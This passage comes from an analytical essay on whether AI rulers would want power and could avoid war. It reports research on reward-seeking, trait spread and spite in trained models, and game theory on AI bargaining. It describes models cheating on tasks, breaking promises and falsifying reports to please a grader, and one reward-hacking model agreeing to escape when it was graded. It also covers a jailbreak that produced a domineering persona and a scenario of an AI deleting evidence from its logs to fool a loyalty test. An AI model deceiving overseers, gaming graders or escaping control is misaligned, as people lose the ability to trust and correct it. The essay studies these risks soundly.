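Language models could also acquire human motives from human writing, as Russell argues. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a model's first stage of training teaches it to continue any text in the manner of its author. Later training teaches it to play one character, usually a friendly assistant. In February 2024, users found a prompt that made Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, play a character called SupremacyAGI instead. SupremacyAGI told people it was their master and ordered one to kneel. Microsoft blocked the prompt within days.

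SupremacyAGI appeared to want rank and obedience for their own sake. But the prompt had supplied the name and mentioned a duty to worship it, so Copilot was completing a story that a person had begun. Boudry would call this the appearance of a motive, like a chatbot's declaration of love. An AI ruler that faithfully imitated a tyrant could still be as bad for its subjects as a real one, provided the imitation lasted. Such imitation shows that models can act ambitious, but whether they do so consistently depends on later training.

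### Training that rewards high scores

Much of that later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever scores well. Its behaviour will look the same in both cases as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers intended.

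Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models were following the grader by changing what they believed it preferred. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. In another set, the preferences were reversed. If a model's style changed to match the grader's supposed preference each time, the model was following the grader. The documents had to give the grader and someone else opposite preferences because a model that learned only what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too.

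Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was not uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

Højmark and colleagues then tested something closer to a moral choice. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The latest version broke it 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which models could falsify regulatory reports, produced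 similar results.

These are good experiments, but they cover one training run by one developer. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers had published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reinforcement learning can apparently make a model seek reward, but does not always do so.

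### Which traits spread

A model can acquire a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a very simple system that chose among 16 actions in response to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. Traits that tended to accompany high quality became more common even though the reward did not depend on them, and traits that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. The Price equation, which biologists use to track evolution, describes this process and in its simplest form relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait is associated with success.

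Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts score better, so each round of training multiplies their frequency relative to the others by 1.5. Their share rises to 27% after one round and 94% after ten. Real training is messier, but a small advantage could turn an occasional habit into a normal one in this way.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. Another essay, *Physics of RL*, suggests, based on a much simplified mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible because pleasing the grader helps on every graded task, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle is useless on others. Seeking more resources might spread for the same reason if it often helped models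 complete their tasks, but dominating others would spread only if the tasks rewarded it.

Good traits can spread too. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model on realistic situations requiring traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. Developers may also be able to anticipate misbehaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation borrowed from population genetics that predicted whether reinforcement learning would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour, using measurements taken before that training began.

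Boudry could fairly take both results as signs that the breeders are getting better at their job, but some breeders are better than others. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in tests by the security startup Gray Swan, the best model cheated in 0.8% of runs, while models from several other companies cheated in more than 10%.

### Do current models want power?

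An AI that seeks high scores does not necessarily seek to rule anyone. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the most flawed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated readily on graded tasks but refused when someone urged it to go rogue and escape to the open internet. The researchers could get it to agree by telling it that it would be graded and placing a grader in plain view. It therefore seemed to misbehave to earn high grades, and to try to escape only when doing so would earn them.

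In an earlier experiment with a more worrying result, Hubinger (2025) and other researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks also reasoned about malicious goals and attempted sabotage. The two findings leave unclear how far a habit of cheating spreads to other behavior, which may depend on details of training that nobody yet understands well.

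Critics used to dismiss misbehaviour in simulations as the product of contrived scenarios. That became harder in 2026, when models attacked real targets that nobody had asked them to attack. However, Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* notes that many of these models were running without their usual security guardrails. In *Laten we stoppen met de AI-agents menselijk gedrag toe te bedelen*, the mathematician Dooms (2026) argues that agents that escape and communicate in secret are showing serious design faults rather than human behaviour. She may be right, but a design fault can still make a system act as if it wanted power. Christiano and Wiblin find no ambition to take over completely, even in the best-known case, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face.

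It is also unclear whether such motives fade as models become more capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in which automated misalignment scores fall from 3.19 for the company's small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for its much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they recognise a test.

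Ambition could also develop after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a score-seeking AI might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task. That copy could then pass the goal to others through shared memory, so this might only have to happen once. The mechanism is plausible for a ruler made up of many connected copies, but it remains a conjecture.

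### Would a ruler in power want more?

Self-preservation and resource-seeking are the best supported of the three motives, at least as means, because almost any long-term goal gives a ruler some reason for both. Some current models show direct evidence of reward-seeking, but there is no such evidence that it grows into a desire to rule. A desire for rank for its own sake is the most speculative, since the case for it rests on role-play and on a kind of selection that has not yet happened.

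Whether a ruler would keep seeking power after gaining it depends partly on whether its goal can ever be satisfied. A ruler that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more land. One that wants to keep a fixed population healthy needs a limited amount of power, and any more is useful mainly as protection. Suppose this second ruler has a 2% chance of being overthrown by a rival, and could remove that danger by fighting a war that it has a 5% chance of losing. If it would lose everything in defeat, it should leave the rival alone. If the chance of being overthrown were 10%, it would prefer the war to doing nothing, even though it had no wish to expand.

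A ruler that sought high scores would have nobody left to grade it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. After taking power, the model with another goal would have no reason to please anyone and would pursue that goal. The model that wanted approval for its own sake might seize control of the scoring and give itself perfect marks. It would then need only enough power to keep anyone from interfering, though it might never be sure how much power that required.

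If AI rulers wanted only to be first, several equal rulers would be more dangerous than a single one, contrary to most fears about concentrated power. Each of the equals would have a reason to bring the others down, while a single ruler would already have what it wanted.

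## Why could highly intelligent rulers still go to war?

Two rulers can reason flawlessly and still fight a war that leaves both worse off than some settlement they could have reached. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) lists the ways this can happen among very capable AI systems, even if they are all rational. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Clifton counts a party as rational if it always does what it expects to serve its goals best.

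Highly intelligent rulers could still go to war for three main reasons. One ruler may have private information that it cannot or will not disclose. One may be unable to commit to a settlement that would suit everyone. Or they may all want a settlement but insist on different ones, which Clifton calls miscoordination. Clifton argues that only a few implausible cases fall outside this list, such as a ruler that refuses to cooperate because it fears that its rival punishes cooperators.

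Fearon had already identified the problems of information and commitment. He left out miscoordination because he assumed that parties would reach a good settlement if one was available. Clifton also discusses preferences, such as spite, that make a ruler less averse to war. These would rarely cause a war on their own, but they make it easier for other problems to cause one.

### Secrets worth keeping

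A and B again dispute a prize of 100, and a war would cost each side 10. A has secretly built a better weapon and puts its chance of winning at 80%. B doesn't know about the weapon and puts A's chance at 50%. A expects 70 from a war and will not settle for less. B expects 40, so it will concede at most 60. They fight, though neither has reasoned badly from what it knew. If A's estimate is right, B would have conceded up to 90 had it known about the weapon.

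If A told B about the weapon, B might not believe it, because a ruler without one would have the same reason to claim it. Fearon proves a version of this point. If neither side loses anything by making a statement, each will say whatever gets it the best terms, so the other learns nothing from it. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might destroy the advantage. If A's secret is a flaw in B's drone software, proving the flaw exists lets B repair it. A ruler may also hide its strength to preserve a surprise attack, or to avoid looking like the aggressor.

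Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added to nearly 150%, well over the 120% at which the bargaining range disappears in the example. Fearon thinks concealed plans and capabilities help explain disagreements like this one.

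Rivals sometimes reveal their strength voluntarily. The strongest party gains by proving its strength, which makes any party that stays silent look weaker. The next strongest then has a reason to do the same, and so on. But Clifton points out that this process can stop when a party can't prove its strength without also exposing a vulnerability or a secret technology. A superintelligent ruler might be better at stealing its rivals' secrets, but the rivals would also be better at keeping them, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

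Rulers can also agree about who would win and still fight. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and both know that A has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war. Only B knows whether war would do 10 or 30 worth of damage to B. B will accept a demand for 70 in either case, but will accept a demand for 90 only if the damage would be 30. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that the damage would be 30, and expects a payoff of 50 from war, then demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A. That is more than 70, so A demands 90 and accepts a 40% risk of war. A more intelligent ruler with the same information would make the same choice.

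German leaders faced a similar problem in July 1914, when they had to guess whether Russia would fight for Serbia. The Russian foreign minister told them that Russia would not tolerate military measures, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Mobilising an army is more persuasive than talking because a bluffer would hesitate to do it, partly because it creates a real danger of war. An honest signal can therefore bring about the war it was meant to prevent.

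All of this assumes that rulers with the same information would agree about the odds, as Harsanyi argued. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, doubts that AI systems would. Everyone interprets evidence using some starting beliefs, and many different starting beliefs are reasonable. An AI system's starting beliefs might depend on the random numbers used to begin its training, or on the opponents it met during training. One ruler could then consider its own threat credible while another thought it was a bluff, and carrying out the threat might be the only way to settle the disagreement.

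### Power that shifts too fast

Ignorance does not explain every war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) notes that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's tactics and resolve quite well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. In the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him".

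Powell's explanation is that power can shift too fast for a settlement to last. Suppose two sides dispute a region that yields 100 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war this year keeps it for both years. Side A would have an 80% chance of winning this year but only 10% next year, and both sides know it. If fighting costs A 10, war this year is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A.

To keep the peace, B could give A all 100 of this year's yield. But next year B could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it would leave A no more than 20. Peace would therefore give A at most 120 over the two years, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so A attacks.

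B would like to prevent this, since it can expect only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 from a war this year. If B could bind itself to give A 80 in both years, A would get 160 and B 40, each 10 more than it could expect from war. But next year B could get 80 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 20. A knows this, so it can't rely on B's promise, even if B makes it sincerely.

Under Powell's general condition, the two sides fight if the rising side's prospects in a war improve from one period to the next by more than both sides together save by not fighting now. B's prospects rise from 30 to 80, a gain of 50, while peace saves only 20. If A's chance of winning had fallen only to 50%, B's prospects would have risen by just 10 and they could have stayed at peace. Likewise, a long decline is less dangerous than a sudden one because the rising side has time to compensate its rival in instalments.

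In this case better foresight makes war more likely. A would have accepted 80 this year if it had expected to remain strong, but it attacks because it correctly predicts its own decline. This is a serious problem for the restraint argument, because A satisfies R3, the premise that intelligent rulers foresee their losses and look for alternatives. R4 fails because neither A nor B can secure the better alternative that both can see.

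An advantage to striking first creates the same problem. Suppose two rulers, A and B, are fighting over something worth 100, and war would destroy 10 of each side's expected share. A would win with a probability of 75% if it attacked first and 45% if B did. A then expects 65 from striking first, and B expects 45 from doing the same. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Powell explains that a ruler that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. AI rulers might have this kind of advantage if an attack could disable a rival's computers before it responded.

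Rulers may also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, as Germany and its opponents did over Czechoslovakia in 1938. For AI rulers, the equivalent might be a chip factory, since whoever receives it can use it to demand more. Fearon showed in later work that two states can keep making such concessions peacefully as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. Powell finds that a war that would destroy 20% of what is at stake becomes certain only if one concession shifts the odds of winning by at least 25 percentage points, which a single factory is unlikely to do.

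*Conflict*, part of the online textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, lists indivisible prizes as a separate cause of war between AIs, but Powell argues that the real obstacle is the inability to commit to a deal. Suppose A and B cannot divide a prize worth 100. They could draw lots, with A winning 60% of the time. Before the draw, the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war. But if B loses, it gets nothing and can still expect 30 from fighting, so the lottery works only if something makes the loser accept the result.

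### Why AI rulers might face larger shifts

Economic growth usually takes years to change the balance of power between human states. An AI that could improve itself might shift that balance much faster. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) describes the standard account, in which instrumental convergence leads an AI to improve itself and each improved version can improve itself further.

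Two rulers, for example, might start with equal strength, but one might double its strength every month and the other every two months. After four months, the faster one would be 16 times as strong as it was at the start, and the slower one only four times. If each ruler's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength, the slower ruler's chance would have fallen from 50% to 20%. The slower ruler would have to decide well before then whether to attack.

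Salib disputes the conclusion that AIs would want to improve themselves. An AI has at least one good reason to hesitate, because a much more capable successor might not share its goals. If AI rulers held back for this reason, the balance between them would be steadier, but only if each knew that its rivals were holding back. A ruler that suspected a rival of secretly improving itself could have the same reason to attack as one that had seen it happen.

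### Chicken and commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both die. One way to win is to throw your steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The other driver must then swerve or die, and being much cleverer than you doesn't give them any other option.

Bargaining over the prize can take the same form. If A and B are equally strong, each expects 40 from a war. Each can either insist on 55 or be flexible:

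| | B is flexible | B insists on 55 |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 45, B gets 55 |
| A insists on 55 | A gets 55, B gets 45 | war: 40 each |

Insisting is the better choice for a ruler who thinks the other is more likely than not to be flexible. If each puts that chance at 60%, both will insist and they will go to war, even though neither has a secret weapon or is in decline. Both have misjudged the other, but it's not obvious how more intelligence would have helped. What B will do depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what A expects of B, and more than one set of these expectations is consistent.

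Thinking for longer can even be a disadvantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to a sufficiently credible threat. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore control the other. Each would like to learn more before making an irrevocable decision but fears that the other will decide sooner, so both commit too early.

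Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely, but define bullying by different standards of fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, find each other's demands outrageous, and fight an all-out war.

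These rules can disagree. Suppose A and B get nothing unless they agree on how to divide 100 units of electricity, and A can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 33 and B about 67, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, their demands add up to 117, more than the 100 available. Both rules have respectable mathematical arguments behind them, and a smarter AI would not necessarily prefer one to the other.

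The natural objection is that a superintelligence would foresee this trap. Kokotajlo replies that AIs might make their commitments before they were wise enough to avoid it, and that an AI, unlike a person, could make a vow irrevocable by rewriting its own code. He says he holds these claims weakly, and they are conjectures about agents much more single-minded than any we know. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) supported the objection by proposing a solution, but within days its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought that the solution might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

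A ruler could make war less likely by adding an escape clause to its demands. For example, it could commit to demanding 60 unless it finds that its rival has made an incompatible demand, in which case it backs down. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), explains that a ruler might refuse to add such a clause because a rival that knew about it would make a high demand and wait for the ruler to give way.

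Torges argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might still have failed to resolve the Cuban missile crisis. They could have agreed that nuclear war was the worst outcome and still disagreed about which settlement was acceptable. They might have looked for a rule to choose between settlements, but each possible rule would have favoured one of them, so they would have had to bargain over the rule as well. Torges admits that reasonable agents might escape this regress by working out together what a fair rule would be, but he does not think AI development is certain to produce such agents.

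Some evidence suggests that people's ideas of fairness depend on their upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AIs trained by different companies might differ in a similar way. Torges thinks there is only weak evidence that different ideas of fairness reduce cooperation, because people may also distrust strangers for other reasons.

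*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues more generally that an AI could be superb at solving tasks and still be poor at reaching agreements with others. Developers usually train AI in a world that it can treat as fixed, but other agents change their behaviour in response to what it does. The argument is plausible, though an AI intended for government would presumably have some training with other agents.

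### Rivalry, ambition and spite

So far A and B have cared only about their own shares. Now suppose each also wants to be ahead of the other, and values an outcome at its own share minus *s* times its rival's. If *s* is 0, it doesn't care how its rival does, and if *s* is 1, it cares only about the gap between them.

In the earlier case, A has a 60% chance of winning, so the expected results of a war are 50 for A and 30 for B. If *s* is 0.5, A values the war at 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 35 and a settlement that gives it a share *x* at *x* − 0.5 × (100 − *x*). A will therefore accept a settlement only if *x* is at least 56.7, whereas without rivalry it would accept 50. By the same calculation, B will concede at most 63.3 instead of 70.

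In general, the width of the bargaining range is 20(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). It is 20 when *s* is 0, about 6.7 when *s* is 0.5, and zero when *s* is 1. The range shrinks as *s* rises because each side's loss of 10 in a war hurts less when the other side also loses 10, and because each unit of territory matters more when giving it up also makes the rival richer. When *s* is 1, the damage from war cancels out, so a war that ruins both sides equally seems no worse to them than an even settlement between equals.

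Rivalry can amplify the other causes of war even if no ruler wants war for its own sake, because it narrows the range of settlements that both rulers prefer to war. Two rulers who are indifferent to each other can avoid war even if their estimates of their own chances add up to 120%, but with *s* at 0.5 the limit is about 107%. A smaller shift in power or a slightly excessive demand is then also enough to start a war. Clifton considers the extreme cases, in which a ruler loses nothing from war by its own standards, quite unlikely. But weaker rivalry also matters, since an *s* of one third already cuts the range in half.

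Rulers can also go to war because they are unforgiving. An unforgiving ruler would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except the one it likes best. If two such rulers prefer different settlements, they will fight as if they had made incompatible commitments.

### How training could produce spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes several ways AI systems could become spiteful, meaning that they want to frustrate others for its own sake. The simplest is training that rewards an AI for beating others rather than for doing well. Suppose one AI is about to score 50 and its opponent 52. The AI could sabotage its opponent, which would lower its own score by 2 points and the opponent's by 5. This would be a mistake if the developers rewarded its score, but if they kept only the winner, it would let the AI win 48 to 47 instead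 of losing. After enough such contests, the AI might come to value its opponents' failures in themselves.

Public competitions can have the same flaw. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* points out that when prizes depend on ranking, an entrant can gain from another's failure. Such prizes also encourage gambling, since a small chance of coming first may be worth more than reliably finishing a little below the top. A contest could therefore favour both spite and risk-taking.

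Spite can also benefit an AI by frightening its rivals. If A has an *s* of 1 and B has no rivalry at all, A will accept nothing below 60, while B will still concede up to 70. They can still make peace, but the half of the range that was best for B is gone. As long as B knows how spiteful A is and gives way, A gets more territory than it would by being reasonable. Training could therefore reward spite, which becomes dangerous when two spiteful AIs meet.

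AIs could also copy vengefulness from people, who often take revenge in ways that do little to deter anyone. Or they could learn to make threats that are never tested in training. If every AI in a training environment believes that cheaters will be made to suffer forever, nobody cheats, so nobody carries out the punishment and training never corrects its severity. The AIs could then follow the same policy in a world where somebody does cheat, perhaps by accident.

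Macé and colleagues argue mostly by analogy with evolution rather than from experiments on AI, and they are not confident that anyone could predict how early habits would shape a system's final goals. Their argument suggests that an easy precaution would be to judge AIs in training by how well they do rather than by whom they beat. It also makes spite less speculative than a general desire to dominate, because it identifies a specific, fairly ordinary kind of training that would reward spite.

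### Which causes does intelligence weaken?

Intelligence helps most with plain mistakes, such as misjudging a rival's strength from evidence that both sides have. It helps less with secrets and shifting power because the rulers in those examples were already reasoning correctly. Greater ability would help them only if it allowed them to do something that human governments can't, such as letting a rival inspect their code or building a successor bound to keep a treaty.

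Clifton thinks that AI rulers might manage this, but sees three obstacles. Early systems might be able to start a devastating war before they could design a successor that anyone would trust. A ruler that spent time making itself transparent might fall behind one that did not. And some minds may be too complicated to summarise, so the only way to find out how hard a ruler would fight would be to run a simulation that takes a lot of computing power. The first two obstacles would matter most while AI rulers were still new, which is also when their relative power might be changing fastest.

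Even if rulers were completely honest about their weapons and intentions, they could make incompatible commitments, because they may have to choose their demands before they know what others have chosen. Honesty would not remove spite either, since a ruler can fully understand its wish for a rival to fail and still have that wish.

Torges suggests that intelligence could make some agreements harder to reach. AI developers today have little idea which bargaining rule would favour their own systems, so they have no strong reason to fight over the choice and could agree on one. But superintelligent rulers might be able to calculate exactly how much they would lose under each rule.

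## Could AI rulers make agreements that human states cannot?

Human leaders can't prove what they intend, and no higher authority can make them keep a treaty. AI rulers would be software, so they might be able to show each other how they make decisions, or alter themselves so that they could not break a promise. They could then avoid many of the kinds of wars that human states fight because of secrets and unreliable promises. This is the strongest reason for optimism about a world with several AI rulers.

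### Programs that read each other

Suppose two rulers have signed a disarmament treaty and each must decide whether to keep it or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 2, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each ruler gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 0. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs to explain an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004.

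In Tennenholtz's version, each ruler hands the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. One program keeps the treaty if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise cheats. If both rulers submit this program, each gets 2. If one ruler submitted a program that cheats instead, the two programs would no longer match, so the other program would cheat too and that ruler would get 0. Neither ruler can gain by changing its program, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

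The exact-copy rule is brittle because one extra space in the code would prevent cooperation. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a sturdier program called DupocBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats otherwise. Nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates without proof that the other side will too.

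The outcome is less obvious when two copies of DupocBot meet, since each needs a proof about a program that is looking for the same proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This is what the theorem requires, so the proof exists, and the copies find it and cooperate as long as they can search far enough.

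Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, although this result depends partly on which programs they included.

Programs can also enforce unequal deals. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general result that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself alone. For example, A's program could cheat a quarter of the time while B's always cooperated, as long as each checked that the other was following this plan. A would average 2.25 and B 1.25, still better for B than 0. Rulers who could read each other perfectly would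 therefore still have to bargain over which deal to write into their programs.

### How much would a ruler need to see?

Today's AI systems are neural networks made up of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably read a network's intentions from those numbers. AI rulers might know each other only partly, perhaps from tests of behaviour or from knowing that the same company built them.

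A treaty can hold even if rulers only partly know each other's plans, as long as cheating gains little. Suppose each ruler has a probability *q* of noticing that the other plans to cheat, and cheats in return if it notices. Cheating then earns 3 if unnoticed and 0 otherwise, an average of 3(1 − *q*). Keeping the treaty earns 2, so it is the better choice if *q* is above one third. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 100, *q* would have to be above 98%, so rulers would need to read each other most accurately for the treaties that mattered most.

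Duclaux and colleagues found a sharp threshold when they varied how much information their programs had about each other. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least an 80% probability to their partner being suitable. All the populations ended up cheating when the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the partner's identity, and all ended up cooperating when it removed 48%. Programs that required certainty needed complete information to cooperate, so very cautious rulers might fail to cooperate even if they had a great deal of information about each other.

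They also proved that if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the rulers can achieve no more with the programs than without them. Testing has this weakness whenever an AI can recognise the tests.

Language models can already predict fairly well how a simple strategy will behave from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names that might give the answer away, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name with gibberish. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

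Newer models would probably do better, but people had written these programs in an ordinary programming language, and a neural network is much harder to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* suggests using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. That may be practical, but an approximate interpreter can't provide the certainty of a proof.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each copy saw its opponent's previous code before rewriting its own. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The copies told to deceive wrote code meant to mislead its readers, but did not do much better than their opponents.

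The researchers then calculated which types would spread if high scorers multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperators or the deceivers. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both. So the ability to read code did not reliably favour honest players, even in games with only two sides and no hidden programs.

### Sharing secrets through copies

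Suppose again that A has a secret weapon that gives it an 80% chance of winning a war, but can't prove this without revealing the design. Clifton describes a solution that human governments could not use. Each ruler makes a copy of itself, and the copies inspect each other in a sealed environment. They send back only the information needed for a deal, in this case A's 80% chance of winning, so the design stays secret.

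Rulers A and B could then divide a prize of 100 into 80 and 20, which would leave each of them 10 better off than a war that cost each side 10. A human arms inspector could also report only one number, but would remember the weapon's design and might sell it. AI rulers could use copies as inspectors and delete them afterward.

Clifton reports a result that he and DiGiovanni published in 2022. If rulers can disclose information on condition that the other side commits to a deal, and can make such commitments binding, then some equilibrium without wasteful conflict always exists. The result is strong, but it assumes that the disclosure is genuine. A could send B a doctored copy of itself that sincerely believed in a weapon that did not exist. To rule this out, B would have to check that the copy matched the system running in A's datacentres, and that A had no other systems hidden elsewhere.

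In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the US government orders two AIs, Agent-4 and Elara-3, to test each other's loyalty, and gives each the other's memory and activity logs. Over a week they run hundreds of tests. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is disloyal, but Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs. Agent-4 also points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's record, so the human experts can't tell for certain which AI to believe.

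### Building a joint successor

Two rulers could also merge their goals in what Clifton calls a "value handshake". They would design a successor together to carry out their treaty, then let it replace them both, so that neither is left to break the agreement.

The successor's goals would depend on what each ruler could get without a deal. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war over stakes worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can then expect 50 from war and B can expect 30, so a merger saves 20. If they divide the saving equally, A's goal gets 60 and B's gets 40.

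In general, A's share is *p* + (*b* − *a*)/2, where *p* is its chance of winning and *a* and *b* are A's and B's losses from fighting, as fractions of the prize. If those losses are equal, each goal's share equals its ruler's chance of winning. If B's losses are 30 instead of 10, A's share rises to 70%, because B has more reason to avoid fighting.

Turning these shares into a single goal takes some care. If each ruler values every doubling of its resources equally, the successor can give A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, and it will divide the resources 60 to 40. But if A wants as many paperclips as possible, B wants as many thumbtacks, and both take the same resources to make, a successor with those weights would get the highest total by making only paperclips. The rulers would then have to write the shares themselves into the treaty. Both could do better than a 60 to 40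 split if they valued different resources, for instance if A cared mainly about land and B about the sea.

The handover itself is dangerous, because a ruler could cheat after its rival had begun to disarm. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* suggests replacing both rulers gradually while each side monitors the other. Suppose each ruler starts with 100 units of equally useful machinery, and the successor has taken over 30 from each. If A then cheats, its remaining 70 units face 130, made up of the successor's 60 and B's remaining 70. A could hide some datacentres, but the successor would be bound to hunt for them, using A's former machinery. This protection is weakest at the beginning, when the successor has only 1 unit from each side and a cheat would have 99 units against 101.

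The plan also requires the rulers to know how to build an AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal. Nobody has solved that problem for superintelligence, though the AI Futures Project expects a treaty-bound successor to be easy to build once someone does. A ruler might not even know its own goals precisely enough to write them down. In AI 2027, Agent-4 can't decide which of its many preferences are its real goals, so it designs a successor to gather power and keep Agent-4 safe. That avoids the question for one AI, but it would hardly work for two rivals, because a shared successor couldn't gather all power for each of them.

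### Making failed bargains less destructive

Even if rulers can make binding promises, they may not agree on what to promise. In the game of Chicken, for instance, they could commit to tossing a coin to decide who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve, each thinks it would do better without the toss.

A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that makes both sides better off however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which two players replace a game of Chicken with a less dangerous version. Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", having committed to accept the new payoffs:

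| | Original payoffs (A, B) | New payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
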